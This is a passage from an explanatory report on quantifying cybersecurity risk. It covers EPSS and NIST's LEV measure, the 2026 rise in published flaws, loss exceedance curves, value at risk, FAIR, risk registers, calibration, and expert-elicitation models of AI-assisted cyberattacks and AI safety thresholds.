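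An EPSS score is hard to use as the likelihood in a calculation of expected loss. A probability of 0.9 means that somebody will probably see an attack somewhere, not that a particular company has a 90% chance of a breach. Failed attempts also count. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of attackers exploiting about 12,000 flaws every month. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a narrower list of flaws known to have been exploited, limited to those that matter to government and critical infrastructure, and it had only 1,228 entries in total in December 2024. To estimate its own likelihood, a company would also need to know whether attackers can reach its copy of the software and whether its other defences would stop them.

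Treating a 30-day probability as a yearly one can cause further errors. If a flaw has a 10% chance of being exploited in every 30-day period, and the periods are independent, its chance over a year is 72%. A team that entered 10% as the yearly probability would understate it about sevenfold.

The estimates can also change when the model does. On 15 June 2026, the day version 5 was due, the probability for one flaw rose from 0.04% to 0.71% (cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*) and for another from 0.09% to 0.69% (cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*). Both flaws remained unlikely targets, so a team's list of urgent repairs might not have changed. But an expected loss based on those figures would have risen about 18-fold for the first and eightfold for the second, probably without any change in attackers' behavior.

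Published attack code is also becoming a less reliable signal. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake attack code written by AI is now common for prominent flaws. The most common reason Peterson's team at the security company VulnCheck rejects a supposed exploit is that it contains no attack code. Empirical Security says that version 5 is better at recognising real attack code, which should reduce the problem.

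### NIST's measure of past exploitation

EPSS deliberately leaves out whether attackers have already exploited a flaw. When its developers tried including this evidence, the model relied on it so heavily that it gave low probabilities to every flaw without a recorded attack. The published probabilities are therefore too low for flaws that attackers have already used.

Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper published by NIST, proposed a measure to help fill this gap. Its inputs are a flaw's past EPSS probabilities, one for each 30-day period since the flaw received its first. Its output is the probability that somebody has observed an attack using the flaw at any time so far:

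LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the EPSS probability at the start of a period. If the last period is incomplete, its p is scaled down to match the shorter length. The product on the right is the chance that no period had an observed attack. Mell and Spring treat the result as a minimum, because EPSS underestimates the chance of another attack once one has occurred.

One example is a flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for the website software WordPress. Its EPSS probability never exceeded 0.16 in 20 periods, but the formula gives a 0.70 chance that an attack had occurred by December 2024. Small probabilities also accumulate across flaws. If each of a thousand flaws has an independent 0.1% chance of being exploited, there is a 63% chance that attackers exploit at least one.

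Mell and Spring applied the measure to 66,125 flaws published since March 2023 and estimated that attackers had exploited 1,006 of them, or 1.5%. For all 273,979 flaws in the data, some dating from the 1980s, the estimate was 14.6%, though they warned that the older data contain more errors. Even if a team selected every flaw with a probability above 0.1, it would find no more than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list. They concluded that the measure could add to such lists but not replace them.

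Nobody knows the measure's margin of error. Testing it requires records of when attackers first exploited each flaw, and Mell and Spring found no suitable public data, so NIST asked companies to supply some. The result also may not be a true minimum because, as Mell and Spring acknowledge, the formula can overstate the chance of past exploitation if the EPSS probabilities are too high or if errors in successive periods are related.

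They also suggest scoring each flaw by the highest of three values: its EPSS probability, its LEV probability, or 1 if it appears on a list of exploited flaws. This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix, but the score mixes the chance of an attack in the next 30 days with the chance of one in the past. It should not be multiplied by a loss, since a flaw that attackers used in 2023 is not certain to be used again in the next 30 days.

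### How fast likelihoods changed in 2026

Even an accurate likelihood estimate can soon be out of date as new flaws are published. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 newly published flaws for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count had reached 100,222 the previous afternoon. Empirical Security notes that Microsoft published 1,408 flaws in a single monthly release, more than the 1,244 it published in all of 2025.

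VulnCheck put the share of these flaws that attackers exploited at about 1.4%, which it described as stable. Because the total doubled, a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws. Applying 1.4% to CVE.ICU's counts gives about 670 for 2025 and 1,370 for 2026 so far. A team could correctly leave its likelihood for each flaw unchanged and still face twice as many attacks through new flaws. The share may also rise later, because attackers have had less time to use recent flaws. Cyentia found that half of the flaws that attackers eventually exploit are first attacked within 139 days of publication. Empirical Security, however, says that the number of exploited flaws has not kept pace with disclosures.

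AI explains at least part of the increase in published flaws, but nobody has measured how much. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, attributed a 164% rise in Mozilla's first-quarter disclosures to AI tools used on the Firefox browser engine, according to SecurityBrief US. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to people searching for flaws with AI. VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, an AI company with a large programme for finding them. Bressers could still be right, since many other researchers and companies use AI tools, but his claim is an expert's judgment rather than a count.

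AI's effect on attacks is less clear. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By the end of September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) had concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

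Reports of actual breaches rose far more sharply in Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. A company's likelihood estimate based on the spring figures would have been too low by a factor of nearly eight, possibly more.

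The number of reports is known, but AI's role in the underlying breaches is mostly suspected, not confirmed. One intrusion at a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to report a breach, so the number of reports can exceed the number of attacks. If AI has made attacks permanently cheaper, the October rate may be the better guide to next year, but if a few campaigns or suppliers account for most of the reports, the rate could fall back towards its spring level.

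## Ways to assess risk without relying on one product

A team that relies on one fixed likelihood can soon be badly wrong. Instead, it can use ranges, assess its largest losses separately, or plan for those losses without first agreeing how likely they are. Each method fixes only some of the problems with multiplying likelihood by impact.

### Building a loss exceedance curve

A loss exceedance curve shows, for each amount, the probability that a year's losses will exceed it. Kaplan and Garrick preferred this curve to the sum of the products. To draw one, a team needs a yearly frequency for each risk and a range that it is 90% sure would contain the loss from one event.

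The firm in the earlier example is worth $50 million and faces petty fraud (risk A) and a rare, ruinous attack (risk B). Fraud still happens ten times a year on average, and the attack once in 1,000 years. But the team now estimates that one fraud costs between $2,500 and $25,000, and the attack between $25 million and $250 million.

Analysts usually fit a lognormal distribution to such a range, because most losses are modest and a few are much larger. If the range runs from L to U, then

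mean of the logs = (ln U + ln L)/2

standard deviation of the logs = (ln U − ln L)/3.29

The 3.29 is the width, in standard deviations, of the middle 90% of a bell curve. For fraud, the mean of the logs is 8.975 and their standard deviation is 0.700. The median fraud costs e^8.975, or $7,900, and the average fraud costs e^(8.975 + 0.700²/2), or about $10,100. The same steps give the attack an average cost of $101 million. Both risks still have the same expected loss, about $101,000 a year.

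A computer then simulates a year. It draws the number of frauds at random from a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, and might get eight. For each of the eight it draws a number z from a standard bell curve and sets the loss at e^(8.975 + 0.700z), so a z of 0 gives $7,900 and a z of 1 gives $15,900. The sum of the eight losses is the total for that year. After 10,000 simulated years, the share of years above any amount is the height of the curve at that amount. This is a Monte Carlo simulation. With enough simulated years, the two curves settle close to these values:

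| Loss in a year exceeds | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 47% | 0.1% |
| $200,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| $1 million | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| $50 million | Practically zero | 0.07% |
| $100 million | Practically zero | 0.04% |

The curves cross at about $270,000. Below that amount, fraud is more likely to cause a loss that large, and above it, the attack is. The chance of ruin is slightly lower than the 0.1% in the earlier example, because about a quarter of attacks would now cost less than the firm's $50 million.

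Krisper recommends comparing such a curve with the organisation's appetite for risk. The firm could, for instance, accept a 10% chance of losing more than $1 million in a year but only a 0.05% chance of losing more than $50 million. Risk A stays within both limits, but risk B exceeds the second.

Ten thousand simulated years are plenty for fraud but too few for the attack, which will occur only about ten times. Random variation could make that five or fifteen, so the estimated chance of ruin could easily be wrong by half. Simulating a million years would largely fix this.

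Running more simulations does not help if the distribution is wrong. Suppose that losses above U follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7, the value Maillart and Sornette found for breach sizes. This fits the team's 90% range exactly as well as the lognormal does. But the chance that a single loss exceeds ten times U is 1 in 100 under the Pareto and about 1 in 2.5 million under the lognormal. The team can't tell from its range which is right, so the far end of the curve depends on the choice of distribution, which the software may have made by default.

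One point on a curve can also be hard to interpret. In the NIST report *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) show a curve for an imaginary organisation with about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more each year. They call this a strong incentive to reduce the risk. That chance implies an expected loss of at least $1.9 million a year, but whether this calls for action depends on the organisation's size and the cost of the safeguards.

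### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Managers often want one or two numbers instead of a curve. The 99% value at risk is the amount that losses exceed in only 1% of years. Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in those years.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% value at risk | $215,000 | $0 |
| 99.95% value at risk | $280,000 | $79 million |
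| 99% expected shortfall | $240,000 | $10.1 million |

Risk B has a value at risk of zero at the 99% level and $79 million at the 99.95% level. A team that reports only one level can therefore make the same risk look harmless or ruinous.

Value at risk can also mislead when a firm adds up its risks. Each of 20 independent risks like B has a 99% value at risk of zero, but together they have one of about $79 million. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the combined figure never exceeds the sum of the separate ones. For these 20 risks together, it is about $150 million, which is below that sum.

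Expected shortfall does reflect risk B, but the firm will almost certainly never have a loss of $10.1 million. That figure is the average of roughly nine years without an attack and one year that costs $101 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists value at risk and CVaR among the measures that analysts can take from a distribution of consequences, and notes that they don't have to express a risk as a single value. For this firm, the expected loss and the chance of losing more than $50 million would together be more informative than any one figure in the table.

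The systems engineer Yacov Haimes proposed a similar pairing for engineering risks in the 1980s. In his method, the analyst divides the possible outcomes into bands, such as ordinary and extreme, and calculates an average for each. The manager sees the average for the extreme band next to the overall average and decides how much of an increase in one to accept in order to reduce the other.

Suppose the firm's extreme band starts at $50 million, and it can afford only one of two safeguards. Better invoice checks would halve the number of frauds, and offline backups would halve the cost of any attack. Either would reduce the expected loss by about $50,000 a year. But the invoice checks would not affect extreme losses, while the backups would cut the yearly chance of one from 0.07% to 0.04% and its average size from $124 million to $88 million.

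The analyst must choose where the extreme band begins, and the average within that band is the hardest quantity to estimate. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, losses above any threshold average 11 times the threshold. If the exponent is 1 or less, both Haimes's extreme average and the expected shortfall are infinite. Value at risk remains finite because it is a single point on the curve.

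### FAIR: breaking down frequency and loss

All of these measures require a frequency and a range of losses. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that the standards body The Open Group maintains, helps a team to estimate them by breaking each into parts:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

loss magnitude = primary loss + secondary loss

Threat event frequency is how often someone acts against the company in a way that could cause a loss. Analysts can divide it into how often attackers come into contact with the company's systems and how likely they are to act when they do. Susceptibility is the probability that the action causes a loss. Primary losses fall on the company directly, such as the cost of rebuilding its servers. Secondary losses come from the reactions of others, such as fines, lawsuits and departing customers, and may not happen.

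The destructive attack from the first example might break down as follows. Intruders reach the company's servers 50 times a year and try to destroy data on one in 500 of those occasions, which makes 0.1 attempts a year. One attempt in five succeeds, so the loss event frequency is 0.02 a year. Rebuilding costs $8 million, and a one in four chance of a further $8 million in claims brings the average loss to $10 million.

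The breakdown shows people where they disagree. Two analysts who put the frequency at 0.02 and 0.002 may find that they agree about the number of attempts but disagree about the backups, which somebody can test. The breakdown also makes secondary losses harder to forget. NIST's current guidance, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), gives the example of a stolen customer database, where the theft itself disrupts nothing but the later loss of customers may cost more than the investigation.

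FAIR does not supply the input numbers. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, build on FAIR but point out that it has no complete procedure for collecting a company's own data or choosing distributions, and that contact frequency and susceptibility are hard to estimate in practice. Breaking a quantity into parts helps only if the team can estimate the parts better than the whole. If four independent guesses are each good to within a factor of three, their product is good to within a factor of nine.

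FAIR also multiplies frequency by magnitude, so it has some of the weaknesses of the simple product. A team that enters single figures will get the same tie between A and B. To get a curve, the team has to enter ranges and run a simulation. The breakdown also does not account for an attacker who moves to another target when susceptibility falls.

### Judging the largest losses without a likelihood

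The simplest way to avoid being misled by a likelihood estimate is to leave it out. A firm can require senior management to review any event that could cost more than $25 million, however unlikely it seems. Management would then review risk B but not risk A. If the company had set its limit below $10 million, the rule would also have flagged the destructive attack that scored only 5 out of 25 on a matrix.

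NIST gives an example of such a limit. A global retailer decides that any outage lasting more than four hours for any customer requires significant corrective action. Its website is down for 7.5 hours over the year, but never for more than four hours at a time, so it stays within the limit.

The rule is easy to apply because it needs only an estimate of impact. However, it doesn't rank the events it selects for review, and it includes any event someone can imagine if the imagined loss is large enough. Risk C, the trillion-dollar blackout with a guessed probability, would qualify automatically. A firm can keep the list short by requiring a credible account of how each event would happen. The rule would still miss a $24 million loss, as well as a series of smaller losses that add up to more than the limit.

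In a stress scenario, the firm assumes that an event has happened and plans its response, without having to estimate how likely the event is. For example, if an attacker erases the servers and backups, rebuilding them might take 30 days, while the firm can pay its staff for only 20 days without revenue. The firm could close that ten-day gap with a credit line or an offline copy of its data.

Scenarios are also a practical way to examine losses that happen together. Quinn and colleagues suggest that an organisation with separate entries for a website outage and a help-desk outage may need a third entry for both at once.

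The British government plans for national emergencies using reasonable worst-case scenarios. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes each as the worst plausible version of a risk, after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. Deciding which extremes to exclude still requires a judgment about likelihood. The pandemic scenario, for example, assumes that half the population falls ill, but the guide says the share could be higher.

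### A matrix with logarithmic axes

Organisations that want to keep a matrix can at least give it better scales. The matrix in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) has five levels of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The register covers 95 risks and scenarios, including new ones for a cyber attack on water infrastructure and a failure of digital systems like the global IT outage of July 2024.

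The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that both axes of the matrix are logarithmic and that each likelihood level is about five times the one before. The boxes on the 2023 matrix get larger to remind readers of this. Lines extending from each risk's dot show the uncertainty in its position, which a single score hides. If each impact level is also about five times the one before, a team can rank the cells by adding the two ratings, as with the indices in FIPS 65.

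The highest and lowest levels are still open-ended, so petty fraud that happens ten times a year would get the same top rating as an event with a 30% chance. The register's designers had no reason to care about this, since they include only fairly unlikely events.

The likelihoods also cover different periods. The government assesses malicious risks over two years, because such threats change quickly, and all other risks over five. A cyber attack and a flood that each have a 5% chance therefore have the same likelihood on the matrix, but the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year.

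Rating impact is a separate difficulty because the register reduces seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and the environment, to one rating. The guide says that the most severe consequences drive this rating. This avoids the fault in OWASP's method, where averaging could hide a bankruptcy.

### What NIST now advises organisations to record

NIST revised the IR 8286 series, its guidance on reporting cyber risk to senior management, in 2025. The central tool in the series is the risk register, a table with a row for each risk and columns for its description, likelihood, impact, exposure, priority and planned response. Managers combine the registers from different parts of the organisation into an enterprise risk register. In one report of the series, NIST (2025) explains how to use these registers to build a risk profile, a ranked list of the most significant risks.

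Quinn and colleagues prefer quantitative methods because a wide variety of data is now available, though they accept that some situations rule these methods out. They also ask that every likelihood cover a consistent period, which prevents the mismatch in the British register. But they define exposure as the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens, so the firm's register would show the same exposure for risks A and B. A loss exceedance curve, which they include as an example, would show the difference between them. NIST offers its register only as a template, so a firm could add a column for the chance of losing more than it can bear.

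NIST's worked examples use the product too. In one, security leaders put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at 50% to 70% and the cost of a successful attack at $1.7 million to $2.4 million. NIST multiplies 60% by $2 million to get an exposure of $1.2 million. The 60% is the chance that an attack takes place, so this calculation assumes that every attack succeeds. NIST adds that the register could instead show a range, from $1.02 million to $1.44 million, but that range varies only the cost. If the likelihood varies as well, the exposure runs from $850,000 to $1.68 million, a range about twice as wide.

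In another example, NIST estimates the cost of a phishing attack from a best case of $35,000, a most likely case of $50,000 and a worst case of $80,000. It gives the most likely case four times the weight of each of the others, which produces an average of $52,500. Its formula for the standard deviation, a sixth of the distance between the best and worst cases, gives $7,500. But its confidence ranges imply a standard deviation of $13,500, and the widest runs from $12,000 to $93,000, well outside the best and worst cases. A reader who copied the example would repeat this error, which the tidy dollar figures make hard to notice.

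### Evidence that the methods work

A team that estimates risk in dollars and yearly frequencies can compare its estimates with what happens later. NIST recommends this comparison and describes it as "common in finance but rarely applied in cybersecurity". No published trial appears to compare the later losses of companies that simulate their risks with those of companies that rate them from 1 to 5, so the case for simulation, like the case for matrices, lacks evidence that the method reduces losses.

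There is better evidence on how well people estimate ranges. In one experiment, the decision researchers Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have contained the right answer 98% of the time. The answer fell outside their ranges at least a third of the time before they received feedback and about a fifth of the time afterwards, so the ranges were still far too narrow. The students were answering general questions, so the result may not apply to security specialists estimating the cost of an attack.

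NIST recommends calibration training of this kind, though it cites no study of its effect on security estimates. It suggests asking experts whether they would bet $100 that the true value lies in their range. At even odds, anyone who is more than 50% confident should accept, so the answer can't show whether an expert is 90% confident. A better question is whether they would rather win $100 if the value is in their range or spin a wheel that gives them a 90% chance of winning $100. An expert who prefers the wheel has made the range too narrow.

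Teams can check their calibration with very little data. If a team estimates 20 ranges, each with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the true value. For a well-calibrated team, 14 or fewer would contain it only about 1% of the time. This check works for phishing costs and short outages, but not for risk B, which the team will probably never observe.

Peters and Eian tested likelihood estimates against later events, which is rarely done. Both work for Mnemonic, a Norwegian company that monitors its customers' networks. They used 12 weeks of data on 110,924 machines at 23 organisations to build a model that predicted which machines would be involved in a security incident the following week. For each week they tested, they trained the model on all the earlier weeks.

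The model scored 0.90 on a standard test of ranking, which means that, given one machine that later had an incident and one that did not, it would rank the first as riskier about 90% of the time. Its probabilities also stayed close to the observed rates. Its accuracy of more than 99.8% means little, because incidents affected only 0.134% of machines in an average week and a model that never predicted one would do about as well. A model trained on data from all 23 organisations generally did better than separate models for each, which suggests that companies gain from pooling their records.

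These results show that the frequency of incidents is partly predictable over a week. Peters and Eian did not model the size of losses, and a reported incident may cost nothing. They also did not test predictions for groups of machines. They give the example of a service that needs four machines and has two spares, so it fails if more than two of the six are hit. If each machine has an independent 0.134% chance of being hit each week, the service fails about once in 21 million weeks. But if intruders take over all six together once in 10,000 weeks, failure is about 2,000 times as likely, and the forecasts for individual machines would look the same.

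### The objection that simulation disguises guesses

Sceptics argue that a simulation starts from the same guesses as a matrix and only makes them look scientific. For the largest losses, they are mostly right. If someone guesses that an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance, simulating more years does not improve that estimate, and readers cannot tell from the smooth curve that it was a guess.

A careless simulation can even hide uncertainty that the team knows about. Suppose the team thinks the yearly chance of risk B is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The average is 0.37%, so the expected loss is about $374,000, almost four times the figure for 1 in 1,000. A team that enters only the middle value will miss this. It should draw a separate curve for each value so managers can see how far apart they are.

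The usual reply is that a rating hides the same guess and loses some of its detail through rounding. Rough estimates are often good enough to tell large risks from small ones. Suppose a team's estimates of frequency and loss are each within a factor of five of the truth 90% of the time, with independent errors. If one risk has ten times the expected loss of another, the team will rank them correctly 88% of the time. If it has only twice the expected loss, the team will be right 64% of the time, not much better than chance.

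An explicit guess is also easier to challenge. By changing one input at a time, a team can see which guess affects the result most and focus its effort there. According to IEC 31010, an international standard that NIST quotes, quantitative techniques generally need high-quality data, but the discipline of applying one can improve understanding even when the result is uncertain. The claim that a team learns from the exercise is easier to defend than the claim that the curve is accurate.

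### Modelling attacks that use AI

The objection is strongest for attacks that use AI, because there are few past losses to learn from. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates must therefore rely heavily on expert judgment, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of experts to estimate the risks of power plants.

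Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product of the attacker's chances of completing each step, given that the previous step succeeded. The researchers first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident reports, other published data and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

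Nine security experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For that scenario alone, each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then did a second round after discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. The simulation drew all its values from one expert at a time instead of mixing the experts' answers at random. This preserved any links between an expert's estimates, such as pessimism about both the number of attackers and the damage.

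In the models' estimates, AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected yearly damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. That count overstates how widely AI helps attackers, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected it to help. The two decreases, in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, are also doubtful. One possible reason given in the language model's output is that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average whether or not AI has any effect.

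Human experts and the language model differed widely on the one scenario that both assessed. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

The human experts were not obviously well calibrated either. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should usually give a wider range. The researchers scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect), and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and present them to help experts find where they disagree.

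The range around each result describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage. It is not a loss exceedance curve, so it cannot give the chance of one catastrophic year.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product to propose a common limit for AI companies. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attacks, the probability of success and the harm per success. It then adds up the results and subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI. Another factor adjusts for how the company releases its system. This factor is 1 for access through a public service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if anyone can download and modify the system.

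Anterola and colleagues assume that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their benchmark comes from California and New York laws that define a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage. On these figures, AI would need to increase cybercrime damage by only 0.2% to reach the benchmark, which is far less than the uncertainty in the $500 billion estimate. They call all their parameter values illustrative and want to replace them with audited measurements and structured expert estimates.

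They also acknowledge that the California law counts damage from a single incident, while their model adds up a year's expected harm. This is the same mismatch as between risks A and B. An AI system that enabled 100,000 extra frauds of $10,000 each would reach $1 billion without causing any catastrophe. A system that added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion attack would have an expected harm of $100 million, a tenth of the benchmark.
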